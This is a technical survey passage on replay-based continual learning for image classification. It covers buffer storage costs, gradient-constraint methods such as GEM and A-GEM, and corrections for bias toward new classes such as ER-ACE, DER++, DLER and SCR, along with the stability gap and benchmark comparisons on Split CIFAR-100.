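A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of one byte each, so it takes 3,072 bytes. The usual network for this benchmark is a ResNet-18 with a third of the normal number of feature maps, which in the version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato has 1,109,240 weights. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the network takes 4.4 MB. This gives the following storage for Split CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks:

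| What the learner keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer of 1,000 images | 3.1 MB |
| LwF: a copy of the previous network | 4.4 MB |
| Online EWC or SI: old weights and importance values | 8.9 MB |
| EWC during the last task: 19 sets of both | 169 MB |
| All 50,000 training images | 154 MB |

Online EWC uses almost three times as much space as the buffer, enough for about 2,890 images, or 29 per class. By the last task, the original EWC needs more space than it would take to store the complete training set.

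A regulariser is therefore "memory-free" only in the sense that it keeps no images. That is an advantage where privacy rules forbid keeping them, but it doesn't save space on this benchmark. The comparison depends on image size. At 224 × 224 pixels, a thousand uncompressed images take about 151 MB, while online EWC on a full-size ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, takes about 90 MB.

Compressing stored images lets a buffer hold more of them in the same space. *Memory Replay with Data Compression for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this in class-incremental learning with multi-epoch training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The buffer had space for 20 original images per class, or 37 at JPEG quality 90, 85 at quality 50 and 200 at quality 10. An intermediate quality gave substantially higher accuracy than the originals. At the lowest qualities accuracy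 fell sharply, because many of the compressed images no longer produced features like those of real ones. Storing features instead of images also saves space, but it works only if the backbone stops changing.

### Using the buffer only as a constraint

In 2017 Lopez-Paz and Ranzato considered it obvious that training on the buffer would make a network overfit to the stored images, meaning that it would learn those images and not their classes. Their method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), uses the stored images only to check each update. The learner keeps separate images for each earlier task k and computes the gradient $g_k$ of their loss. The gradient g from the new batch is acceptable if

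$$g^\top g_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } k < t$$

where t is the current task. By the Taylor expansion used earlier, a small step along −g then doesn't raise the loss on any old task's stored images. If g breaks one of these conditions, GEM replaces it with the closest vector $\tilde g$ that meets all of them. Finding that vector is an optimisation problem with one unknown per weight, over a million in this case, but an equivalent form has only one unknown per earlier task.

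The expensive part is computing a gradient for every earlier task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, also found that, late in the stream, almost every new gradient violates at least one of the conditions. Their averaged version, A-GEM, has a single condition. It draws one random batch from the whole buffer, computes its gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$, and changes g only if the product of the two is negative:

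$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

If g = (1, 1) and $g_{\text{ref}}$ = (−1, 0), their dot product is −1, so a step along −g would raise the buffer's loss. The formula subtracts −1 times (−1, 0) from (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The step now changes only the second weight, which doesn't affect the buffer's loss.

In a single pass over Split CIFAR-100 with task labels at test time, GEM reached 61.2% accuracy after 5,238 seconds of training, and A-GEM reached 62.3% after 449 seconds. Both kept about 13 images per class. Sequential training reached 42.9%, EWC 42.4% and the i.i.d. reference 68.3%. Chaudhry and colleagues chose each method's settings on three of the 20 tasks and reported results on the other 17, so tuning did not require repeated passes over the evaluation tasks. Because A-GEM constrains only the average loss over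 the buffer, one task can get worse while another improves, which GEM's separate constraint for each past task is designed to prevent.

### Why a constraint is weaker than training

A-GEM requires each step not to raise the buffer's loss, whereas ER lowers that loss directly. The earlier two-weight example, with old loss ½(w₁ − 1)² and new loss ½(w₁ + w₂ + 1)², shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose the buffer's loss equals the old loss, and training starts at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1.

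The old gradient is zero at the starting point, so A-GEM's condition holds and the learner takes the same first step as it would without protection. That step leads to (0.8, −0.2), where the old loss is 0.02. The gradients now conflict, so A-GEM removes the component along $w_1$, and only $w_2$ changes from then on. Training ends at (0.8, −1.8), where the new loss is zero and the old loss is still 0.02. ER, which minimises the sum of the two losses, ends at (1, −2), where both are zero.

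A-GEM never repairs the early damage because its condition applies only to gradients at the current weights. GEM was originally designed to keep each old loss no higher than it was when the previous task ended, but the gradient test doesn't use that earlier value. If curvature or an unrepresentative batch lets an old loss rise, the higher loss becomes the new baseline. In ER, a rise in the old loss makes the old gradient larger, which pulls the weights back.

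ER gives up A-GEM's guarantee that, to first order, a single step won't raise the buffer's loss. With g = (1, 1) and a smaller memory gradient of (−0.5, 0), the sum is (0.5, 1), and a descent step along it raises the buffer's loss by about 0.25η. A-GEM would again have used (0, 1). Experiments still favour ER. In the 2019 study, after 1,000 training examples, A-GEM had not learned all its stored images, while ER classified all of its stored images correctly and also did better on test images.

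### A handful of images per class

The 2019 study was a direct test of the claim that training on a tiny buffer must fail. The learner made one pass over 17 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes and had task labels at test time. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Method | 1 image per class | 3 | 5 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, ring buffer | 56.2% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| ER, reservoir sampling | 53.1% | 59.7% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
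| A-GEM | 54.9% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 63.1% |

Sequential training reached 40.6%, EWC 41.2% and a network with access to all the data 68.3%. Storing a single image per class thus added about 15 points. Several results are uncertain by two to four points, so the gap between ER and A-GEM at one image per class could be due to chance. Reservoir sampling did worse than the ring buffer at one image per class, where it leaves many classes with no stored images, but did better at five or more.

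Chaudhry and colleagues found that a network could memorise its stored images, with a loss on them close to zero, and still do well on other images of the same classes. To find out why, they trained a network on one task of rotated MNIST digits and then on a second with a different rotation, keeping ten images from the first, one per digit. Accuracy on the first task was 85% when the second began. It fell to 40% when the network then trained only on the ten stored images, so a network can overfit a tiny buffer if it trains on nothing else. When the network trained on the ten images together with the new task, it kept more of its accuracy on the first task than when it trained on the new task alone, whatever the angle between the tasks.

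The proposed explanation is that the new images act as a regulariser. The network can't overfit the ten stored images while it is also fitting thousands of others that need similar features. If so, the benefit should depend on how related the tasks are, and it did. When the rotations differed by less than 20 degrees, training on the new task improved performance on the old one even without a buffer. When the second task's digits were nearly upside down, so that a 2 could look like a 5, training on both sets gave 30% accuracy, compared with 40% from training on the stored images alone.

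The stored images also need only to preserve what the network learned from all the images of the first task. This is easier than teaching it the task from ten examples.

### Overfitting, repeated steps and augmentation

Replay works despite overfitting to the stored images, but the overfitting still lowers accuracy. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, mapped the old task's loss around the weights that replay reaches, in offline training with ten passes per task. The old task has a region of low loss surrounded by a ridge of high loss. The final weights were inside the low-loss region, close to the ridge, when the loss was computed on the stored images, but on the ridge when it was computed on the full training data. The two differ because the loss on a few images puts the edge of the region in slightly the wrong place.

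Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022), in *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, analysed the online case. They prove that ER with reservoir sampling minimises a weighted loss in which each old image in the buffer counts $\beta\lambda$ times as much as a new one, where

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{images per task}}{\text{places in the buffer}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1 + 2N_{\text{cur}}/N_{\text{past}}}$$

The factor β comes from the mixture of old and new images in each step. It lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the stream grows longer. When batches from the stream and the buffer are the same size, the ratio λ is the average number of times that training replays each place in the buffer during one task. With 2,500 images per task and 1,000 places, λ is 2.5. The risk of overfitting therefore depends on the size of the tasks as well as the size of the buffer. With 2,000 places, Zhang and colleagues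 found much more overfitting on a dataset with λ = 6 than on one with λ = 1.12.

Taking several gradient steps on each incoming batch, with a fresh draw from the buffer each time, multiplies the number of replays. It also weakens the regularising effect of the new images, because every step uses the same ten and the network soon fits them. After about five steps, the loss on the incoming batch was 10 to 100 times lower than on the buffer batches, so the later steps effectively trained on the buffer alone. On a two-task test with 100 stored images per task and ten steps per batch, the old task's loss ended at 2.1 on the stored images and 7.9 on test images.

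With only one step per batch, however, the network learns too little from a stream it sees once. More steps fix this underfitting but worsen the overfitting, so the net gain is small. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 in which taking five steps instead of one improved accuracy by 1.7%.

Their remedy is to combine repeated steps with data augmentation, which randomly alters each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, without changing its class. Each step then uses a different version of every image. The loss on the incoming batch falls more slowly, so the new images continue to regularise training, and the network can't fit the stored images by memorising their exact pixels. Across four single-pass benchmarks, the combination beat plain ER by 9% to 17%. In the same analysis of the old task's loss, the final weights stayed clear of the ridge for test images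 too. Augmentation slows learning, which is a problem for a network that takes only one step per batch, but the extra steps make up for it.

### When replay provably helps or harms

Replay usually reduces forgetting in experiments, but *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that replaying an old example can increase it in linear models that train on each task until they fit it. Three examples are enough to show this. Take a model with three weights, all zero at first, whose output is the product of the weights and the input. The first task has two examples, A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.4, 1, 0.2), both with the target 0, so the model already fits them. The second task has the example C = (0, 1, 0) with the target 0.2. As before, gradient descent stops at the nearest solution.

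| Trained on during the second task | Final weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| C and B | (−0.4, 0.2, −0.2) | −0.4 | 0 |
| C, A and B | (0, 0.2, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, training on the new task causes error on B but not on A. Replaying B removes that error, but the smallest weight change that does so also alters the first weight, on which A depends, so the squared error on the first task rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Replaying both examples removes all the error. The harm can be much larger in a longer sequence. If A belongs to almost every task and the learner replays B during the last one, average forgetting stays constant as tasks accumulate instead of shrinking towards zero.

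Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples raises forgetting on average, so an unlucky choice of example is not the only cause. Every task has some free directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the task's outputs. In these linear models, as in the two-weight example, forgetting is worst when the free directions of the two tasks meet at about 45°. Replay removes some of the second task's free directions, which can push a small angle towards 45°. Replay can't increase forgetting if there was none without it. It also can't do so on average, over randomly chosen solutions, if the smallest angle between the two sets of free directions is above 45°.

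Replay can also increase forgetting in nonlinear models. In a class-incremental test on MNIST, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, and replay always reduced forgetting. When the network instead learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suspect that the similar shapes of 0 and 6 make the boundary between them sensitive to which images the buffer holds. The practical risk looks small because even a modest buffer holds more than four images, but it does apply to the tiny buffers that do surprisingly well on average.

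*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two replay schedules, deriving exact expressions for forgetting in linear models with more weights than examples. The first mixes old and new examples, as ER does, while the second learns the new task and then revisits the old tasks one at a time. Revisiting afterwards works better when the tasks are dissimilar, by a margin that grows with the dissimilarity, because mixed training then combines conflicting gradients. Tests with deep networks supported a hybrid that mixes in similar old tasks and revisits dissimilar ones later. An online learner can't easily revisit tasks this way, because it would have to know when a task ends, and its accuracy on old tasks would be poor until it revisited them. The theory also assumes that the model has not trained on the stored examples before, whereas a real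 buffer holds images the network has already seen.

In theory, a larger buffer helps, with diminishing returns. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) bounds the gap between training and test loss by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m+n}$, where m is the size of the buffer and n is the number of examples in the current task. With 2,500 images per task, doubling the buffer from 1,000 to 2,000 images lowers $1/\sqrt{m+n}$ by about 12%.

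Even an unlimited buffer does not always prevent forgetting. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) analyses a small convolutional network that learns a series of two-class tasks with known task identity and retrains on all past data at each new task. Part of each image carries the task's signal and the rest is noise. The network can fit its training images by learning the signal or by memorising the noise, which does not help on new images. Task p contributes to learning task k's signal in proportion to $\alpha_p^3 A_{p,k}$, where $\alpha_p$ is the strength of task p's signal and $A_{p,k}$ is the overlap between the two tasks' signals. The cube comes from the network's cubic activation function, so a signal twice as strong counts eight times as much.

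If the accumulated noise of later tasks outweighs the signal for an early task, accuracy on that task can fall from almost perfect to near chance, even though its data stays in the training set. Accuracy on a task that the network first learned badly can improve if later tasks share its signal. Ding and colleagues conclude that teaching the tasks with the strongest signals first helps, but a learner on a stream can't choose the order of its tasks. Their experiments used synthetic data. Joint training does well on CIFAR and MNIST, which suggests that the signal in those images is strong enough to avoid the worst case.

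None of these replay theories covers a single pass with a small buffer.

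## Replay's bias toward new classes and the methods that correct it

A replay buffer returns old images to training, but each old class still gets far fewer images than each new one. By the end of the last of Split CIFAR-100's 20 tasks, an average ER batch of 20 images contains 2.1 images of each of the five new classes and 0.1 of each of the 95 old ones, a ratio of 21 to 1.

### Where the bias comes from

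The head adds a constant to each class's logit, the same for every image. Averaged over many batches, the gradient of the loss with respect to this constant is the mean probability the network gives the class minus the class's share of the training images. The constant stops changing only when the two are equal, so the network ends up giving a new class 21 times the probability of an old one on average. If a network fits this mixture perfectly and is given an image that looks equally like an old class and a new one, the new class's logit is higher by ln 21, about 3, and the new class gets 95% of the probability they share. This bias is a mistake on a test set where all classes are equally common.

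Mai, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *Supervised Contrastive Replay* that ER assigned most test images to the ten latest classes after a single pass over CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images.

The imbalance between new and old images in training is only part of the cause. Caccia and colleagues removed it on Split CIFAR-10 by replaying no images per step during the first task and 10, 20, 30 and 40 during the later ones. ER still did worse than Ahn and colleagues' SS-IL, which computes the softmax for each image over only the classes in that image's task. After a single pass with 20 stored images per class, ER scored 21.0% and SS-IL 30.3%. With 100 per class, ER scored 37.8% and SS-IL 39.1%.

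Caccia and colleagues trace the remaining damage to the start of each task. The backbone has not yet learned the new classes, so it places their images near or between the clusters of old ones. Suppressing the old classes then pushes their weight vectors in the head away from these features. In a test with 20 stored images per class, 100 steps of ER on the second task moved the old weight vectors far from the images they should match, and they were still misaligned after 400 steps. With a larger buffer, the network repairs more of this damage later in the task.

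### Separate losses for new and stored images

Experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy (ER-ACE), the method that Caccia and colleagues propose, keeps new images from acting on old classes directly:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}}(X_{\text{buffer}},\, C_{\text{old}} \cup C_{\text{cur}}) + L_{\text{ce}}(X_{\text{new}},\, C_{\text{cur}})$$

Here $L_{\text{ce}}(X, C)$ is the usual loss on the images X with a softmax over only the classes in C. $C_{\text{cur}}$ contains the classes in the incoming batch, and $C_{\text{old}}$ contains all the others seen so far. The new images get the masked loss of Zeno and colleagues, which excludes the old logits. The model learns to distinguish old from new classes through replay, because new images that enter the buffer return in later replay batches. At the end of a balanced stream, these batches contain all classes about equally often.

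These corrections slow learning of the current task. Halfway through the last of 20 equal tasks, only 2.6% of the images in the buffer belong to that task, so a replay batch of ten includes one about every four steps. In Caccia and colleagues' experiments, ER fitted the current task abruptly, while ER-ACE learned it gradually. SS-IL did worse than chance on the current task because no part of its loss compares classes from different tasks.

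ER-ACE takes the classes from the batch labels, so it needs no task boundaries. Caccia and colleagues also blurred the boundaries on CIFAR-10 by mixing the classes into one another over time. In the extreme version, each incoming batch contained one class, so its masked loss was zero and the network learned only from its buffer. With 20 stored images per class, ER-ACE still reached 32.8% accuracy in a single pass, compared with 23.1% for ER, so plain training on the incoming images lowered accuracy on this small benchmark.

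### Replaying old logits

Dark Experience Replay++ (DER++), from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, leaves the loss on new images unchanged and strengthens the replay. When an image x enters the buffer, the learner also stores the logits z that the network gave it at that moment. Each step draws two batches from the buffer and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\lVert z' - h_\theta(x') \rVert^2 + \beta\, \ell\big(y'', f_\theta(x'')\big)$$

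where $h_\theta$ gives the current logits, $f_\theta$ the current probabilities and ℓ the ordinary loss. The α term holds the logits of the images in one batch near their stored values, while the β term trains on the true labels of the other.

Logits carry more information than a label, for example that a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Buzzega and colleagues match logits instead of probabilities because the softmax discards information, such as a rise of every logit by the same amount. The α term corrects each logit in proportion to how far it has drifted, even while the network still classifies the stored image correctly, whereas ordinary replay reacts only as the probability of the right class falls.

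An image stored just after a task switch has poor logits because the network has not yet learned its class, and Buzzega and colleagues added the β term for this reason. The problem is wider in a single pass, because the learner computes every image's logits before its first training step on that image. Buzzega and colleagues trained for 50 passes per task on CIFAR-10 and 100 on TinyImageNet, so their network could have learned an image before storing its logits. Caccia and colleagues found that the version without the β term did no better than ER in a single pass.

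DER++ records logits throughout the stream, so it doesn't need task boundaries, whereas LwF copies the whole network at each one. For CIFAR-100, an image's 100 logits take 400 bytes, about 13% as much space as the image itself.

### Directions and lengths in the head

An ordinary logit combines two quantities. If $w_c$ is the head's weight vector for class c, h the features of the image and $b_c$ the class's constant, then

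$$z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c = \lVert w_c \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos(w_c, h) + b_c$$

A cosine logit keeps only the angle, multiplied by a fixed number, usually 10. Lin, Feng and Lee (2026), in *DLER*, proposed Dual-Logit Experience Replay, which uses the two kinds of logit for different images:

$$L = \ell_{\cos}(\text{new}) + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{dot}}(\text{buffer}) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell_{\cos}(\text{buffer}) + \lambda L_{\text{sc}}$$

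The subscripts name the logits that enter the softmax, and "dot" means the ordinary ones. The last term draws images of the same class towards one direction, so that a correction learned on a few stored images also helps other images of that class. The network uses ordinary logits at test time.

The gradient of a cosine with respect to $w_c$ is perpendicular to $w_c$, so a small step on a new image rotates the weight vectors but barely changes their lengths. It does not change the constants. Only replay sets the lengths and constants, and most replayed images belong to old classes, so the old classes end up with longer weight vectors. These longer vectors offset the angles that favour the new classes.

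Lin and colleagues tested the core of the idea on CIFAR-100, split into two stages of 50 classes, with 5,000 stored images. They used ordinary logits for all replay.

| Training and test logits | All classes | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, ordinary logits throughout | 27.3% | 17.7% | 36.9% |
| Cosine for new images, ordinary for replay, cosine at test | 21.3% | 0.5% | 42.2% |
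| The same network, ordinary logits at test | 29.5% | 30.9% | 28.1% |

The last two rows use the same network, so changing only the lengths and constants raised its accuracy on old classes from 0.5% to 30.9%. Compared with ER, accuracy rose 13.2 points on old classes and fell 8.8 on new ones, a net gain of 2.2 points overall. Most of the correction moved errors from old classes to new ones. The setting α controls this trade-off. Raising it lowered accuracy on current classes, while accuracy on old classes first rose and then fell.

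Researchers disagree about which part of the classifier head is biased. Mai and colleagues found that, after training with ER on ten tasks, average weights were much higher for new classes than for old ones. In Lin and colleagues' two-stage test, ER gave old classes slightly longer weight vectors than new ones (2.08 against 1.86), and the bias was in the angles and the constant terms.

DLER also changes which images the buffer keeps. Each class gets an equal quota, and within it the learner keeps the images whose correct class has a higher probability under ordinary logits than under cosine logits. The rule needs no task boundaries, but the learner must rescore the whole buffer after every step. A 1,000-image buffer adds about 1,010 forward passes to each step that trains on 20 images. Lin and colleagues found that the rule helped most with the smallest buffers.

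### Classifying by class means

Supervised Contrastive Replay (SCR), the method of Mai and colleagues, removes the head altogether. It classifies an image by the nearest class mean:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

where f is the backbone and the sum runs over the $n_c$ stored images of class c. There are no class weights for new images to push down, and when the backbone changes, the means change with it. Mai and colleagues first made only this replacement in five replay methods, and all five improved on three datasets. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a single pass and 1,000 stored images, it raised ER from 11.2% to 16.8%.

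Class means work best when the images of a class lie close together, so SCR trains the backbone with a contrastive loss. Each step combines ten new images with 100 from the buffer and adds an altered copy of each. For every image i in this batch, with P(i) the other images of its class, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_i^\top z_j/\tau}}$$

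Here z is the normalised output of a small extra network applied to the features, and τ is a temperature. The loss falls as the z values for images of the same class get closer together and those for images of different classes get further apart.

This loss does not by itself prevent the disturbance at a switch, because new images still push old ones away. Caccia and colleagues tested a related loss on Split CIFAR-10 with 20 stored images per class. Accuracy was 28.5% when new images pushed away images of all other classes, close to ER's 26.7%, and 41.9% when they pushed away only images of the incoming classes. SCR's large replay batch probably compensates, since old images greatly outnumber new ones in each step. With 2,000 stored images, SCR's accuracy rose with the size of the replay batch up to about 200 and then fell, which Mai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. SCR did no better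 than ER when Lin and colleagues gave it ten replayed images per step.

SCR needs no task boundaries, but it must pass the whole buffer through the backbone before it can predict with up-to-date means. Caccia and colleagues measured this computation for iCaRL, an older method that also uses class means. On Split CIFAR-100 with 100 stored images per class and a test after every ten batches, iCaRL used 294 trillion arithmetic operations and ER used 17 trillion.

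### Choosing the images

Other methods keep the loss and the head but change which images the buffer stores. Gradient-based Sample Selection (GSS) keeps images whose gradients point in different directions, so that the buffer represents many ways an update could do harm. It needs no task boundaries, but Buzzega and colleagues found it too slow for larger datasets. Mai and colleagues found that it left some classes with few or no stored images, which makes class means unreliable, and that random storage worked much better for SCR.

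Maximally Interfered Retrieval (MIR), from Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, changes which stored images the learner replays. The learner draws a set of candidates from the buffer, 50 in the usual implementation, and takes a trial step on the new batch. It then computes how much that step would raise the loss on each candidate:

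$$\delta_i = \ell(x_i;\, \theta - \eta g) - \ell(x_i;\, \theta)$$

where g is the gradient of the new batch. After undoing the trial step, it replays the candidates with the largest increases. The replay thus goes to the old images that the new batch is about to damage. On Split CIFAR-100, MIR used 41 trillion operations, more than twice as many as ER.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Replay Through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* that a large increase in loss can be misleading. If a stored image has a wrong label, an update that improves the prediction also raises the loss, and replaying the image then reinforces the error. Their method averages each image's increase with those of images that have similar features. For example, an image with an increase of 3 and a weight of 1 scores only 1 if its neighbours have an average increase of 0 and a combined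 weight of 2. An image with an increase of 1.5 whose neighbours have the same increase still scores 1.5, so it takes priority.

| Method | What it changes | Task boundaries during training |
|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | Loss on new images | Not needed |
| DER++ | Loss on stored images | Not needed |
| DLER | Loss on both, and storage | Not needed |
| SCR | Classifier and loss | Not needed |
| GSS | Storage | Not needed |
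| MIR | Retrieval | Not needed for the score, but the original version uses task identity to avoid replaying the current task |
| SS-IL | Softmax for new and stored images | Needed |

### The stability gap

Experimenters usually test a model on old tasks only when it finishes training on a new one. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after training switches to a new task, then partly recovers. The paper calls this the stability gap. Lasting forgetting is the part of the drop that remains after training on the later tasks ends.

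In the two-weight model, a gap can open even with a perfect buffer. ER again starts at (1, 0), where the old loss is zero, and minimises the sum of the old and new losses with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.80, −0.20) | 0.020 | 1.280 |
| 8 | (0.42, −0.89) | 0.166 | 0.142 |
| 50 | (0.87, −1.79) | 0.008 | 0.003 |
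| End | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |

At the start the old loss has no gradient, so replay does not affect the first step. The old gradient grows only as the old loss rises, and it takes eight steps to stop the rise. De Lange and colleagues give the same explanation for real networks. The explanation also applies to EWC, SI and LwF, whose penalties are zero until the weights or outputs move, and all three showed a gap in their tests. GEM also showed a gap, which was larger than ER's on Split MNIST, although GEM constrains even the first step. De Lange and colleagues only partly explain this result.

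They propose two measures for the worst moment. Write $a_i(n)$ for the accuracy on task i after step n. Then

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \min_n a_i(n), \qquad \text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{k}\, a_k + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\,\text{min-ACC}$$

where n runs over all steps since the end of task i, and $a_k$ is the present accuracy on the current task. Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) is a lower bound on average accuracy.

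Their main test ran ER on 100 ImageNet classes split into 20 tasks, with ten passes per task, 10,000 stored images and no task labels. Final average accuracy was 32.9%, but min-ACC was 0.5% and worst-case accuracy 4.1%. Given the reported forgetting of 32.3 points, this implies that an average earlier task scored about 63% just after training, fell to almost zero at its worst and recovered to about 31%, so roughly half of the drop was temporary.

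After a single pass over Split CIFAR-10, ER reached 41.8% accuracy, but its accuracy on every earlier task had dropped to zero at least once during training. On Split MNIST, also in a single pass, standard forgetting was only 5 points, but accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten steps. This temporary drop also grows faster than lasting forgetting as tasks become less similar. On three tasks of rotated digits, raising the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points and min-ACC by 25.1. Storing every past image of Split MNIST made the drop smaller but didn't remove it.

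ER-ACE addresses the cause more directly because new images no longer lower the logits of old classes. In the two-task illustration by Caccia and colleagues, its accuracy did not drop at the task switch.

### Replay without an offline phase

Some methods inspired by sleep pause the stream and rehearse old images in an offline phase. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, asked whether a network could do all its replay without this pause. In their network, only the most active 10% of units in each hidden layer fire for a given image. The learner applies replay updates only to hidden connections that have a silent unit at one end, so replay hardly alters how the network processes the current batch. Units that have just fired also stay silent for the next batch, which frees more connections for replay.

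They tested this on class-incremental Split MNIST with five passes per task, 1,000 stored images, and 16 new and 16 replayed images per step. In the offline comparison, the network rehearsed on 20 batches of 256 stored images after each pass. Online accuracy is the score on each incoming batch before the network trains on it. Anytime and worst accuracy come from tests every 50 batches on all classes seen so far. The gap is the drop in accuracy from just before a task switch to the lowest point in the next thousand batches, averaged over the four switches.

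| Method | Online | Anytime | Worst | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay into silent connections, with resting units | 97.7% | 94.9% | 66.2% | 1.5 |
| The same without resting units | 97.6% | 94.1% | 63.9% | 16.9 |
| ER | 97.5% | 96.0% | 72.6% | 3.3 |
| DER++ | 97.0% | 96.6% | 72.7% | 2.0 |
| Offline rehearsal | 87.6% | 83.3% | 33.1% | 38.4 |
| No replay | 91.3% | 43.0% | 18.7% | 51.8 |

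Offline rehearsal ended at about 89% accuracy, not far below the new method's 91.6%, so testing only at the end would have missed most of offline rehearsal's 38-point gap. In a single pass with one rehearsal phase per task, offline rehearsal reached only 76.9%, against the new method's 91.8%. Resting the units did the most to close the gap. Restricting replay to silent connections mainly kept the current predictions steady. Without resting units, replay changed 0.30% of these predictions with the restriction and 4.39% without it. ER and DER++ had slightly larger gaps than the new method but better anytime and worst accuracy, because they could use all their connections to repair old tasks.

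The gap alone doesn't separate temporary from lasting loss. The network without replay has the largest gap, and it never recovers. Testing every 50 batches can also miss brief dips. In De Lange and colleagues' Split MNIST runs, min-ACC was 73.0% when tested after every step and 91.3% when tested every 100 steps.

### Has a network that recovers forgotten anything?

By the standard measure, a network whose accuracy on old tasks dips and then recovers has not forgotten them, since that measure compares accuracies only at the ends of tasks. De Lange and colleagues describe the recovery as at least partly relearning from the buffer. Recovery was weaker with smaller buffers in their tests, which supports this. But Inamdar and colleagues found that networks can relearn old tasks from five examples per class, so the networks must have kept much of what they knew. The dip probably reflects both lost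 knowledge and knowledge that the head temporarily can't use.

If a model is deployed after training ends, only its final accuracy matters, but a model in use while it learns makes more errors during each dip in accuracy. A task in the 20-task Split CIFAR-100 lasts 250 steps, so a dip of 50 steps after each switch would affect about a fifth of the stream. De Lange and colleagues also warn that someone who controls the incoming data could deliberately cause a sudden shift to lower the model's accuracy.

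A method can score well on a test at the end of the stream even if it is useless until then. GDumb stores images in a buffer during the stream and trains on them only after the stream ends. On Split CIFAR-10 with 100 stored images per class, Caccia and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 61.3% for GDumb and 53.7% for ER-ACE. Accuracy averaged over the whole stream was zero for GDumb and 61.7% for ER-ACE.

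## How the methods compare when training starts from random weights

Most studies of online learning start from random weights, so the network must learn its features from the same stream that later overwrites them, and scores are low as a result. The small ResNet-18 that most of these studies use reaches about 50% on CIFAR-100 after 70 passes over shuffled data. In a single pass without task labels and with one or two thousand stored images, the better online methods reach 20% to 30%.

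### Class-incremental scores in three studies

Mai, Li and colleagues (2021) made an early systematic comparison of nine methods in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*. The table shows their results on Split CIFAR-100 alongside those from the 2023 evaluation by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues and the 2026 study in which Lin and colleagues proposed DLER. All three studies used incoming batches of ten images and replayed ten stored images per step, except that SCR replayed 118 in the 2023 evaluation.

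| | 2021 survey | 2023 evaluation | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 of 5 classes | 20 of 5 classes | 10 of 10 classes |
| Stored images | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps per incoming batch | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Data augmentation | None | Crops and flips | Several kinds |
| Sequential training | 3.7% | – | 5.9% |
| EWC++ (no images stored) | 3.7% | – | – |
| LwF (no images stored) | 7.2% | – | – |
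| A-GEM | 3.6% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| ER | 17.0% | 28.2% | 17.6% |
| MIR | 18.2% | 29.4% | 18.1% |
| DER++ | – | 29.3% | 17.2% |
| SCR | – | 28.3% | 16.2% |
| SS-IL | – | – | 21.9% |
| ER-ACE | – | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| DLER | – | – | 25.1% |
| GDumb (trains only on the buffer) | 22.1% | 18.5% | – |
| i.i.d. reference | – | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Joint training, 70 passes | 49.7% | – | – |

A network that assigns every image to the latest task can score at most 5% with 20 tasks and 10% with 10. Sequential training, A-GEM and EWC++ (an online variant of EWC) all scored below these limits.

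Mai and colleagues traced the failure of EWC++ to its penalty strength λ. Protecting the old classes took a large λ, but above a certain value the penalty's gradients exploded. The arithmetic for a single weight shows how this can happen. If the weight is a distance d from its old value, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes that distance to

$$d' = (1 - \eta\lambda F)\, d$$

where F is the weight's Fisher value. Once ηλF exceeds 2, every step overshoots the old value and lands further away than before. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1,000, this happens to any weight with a Fisher value above 0.02. A λ large enough to protect weights with tiny Fisher values therefore makes training diverge for weights with larger ones.

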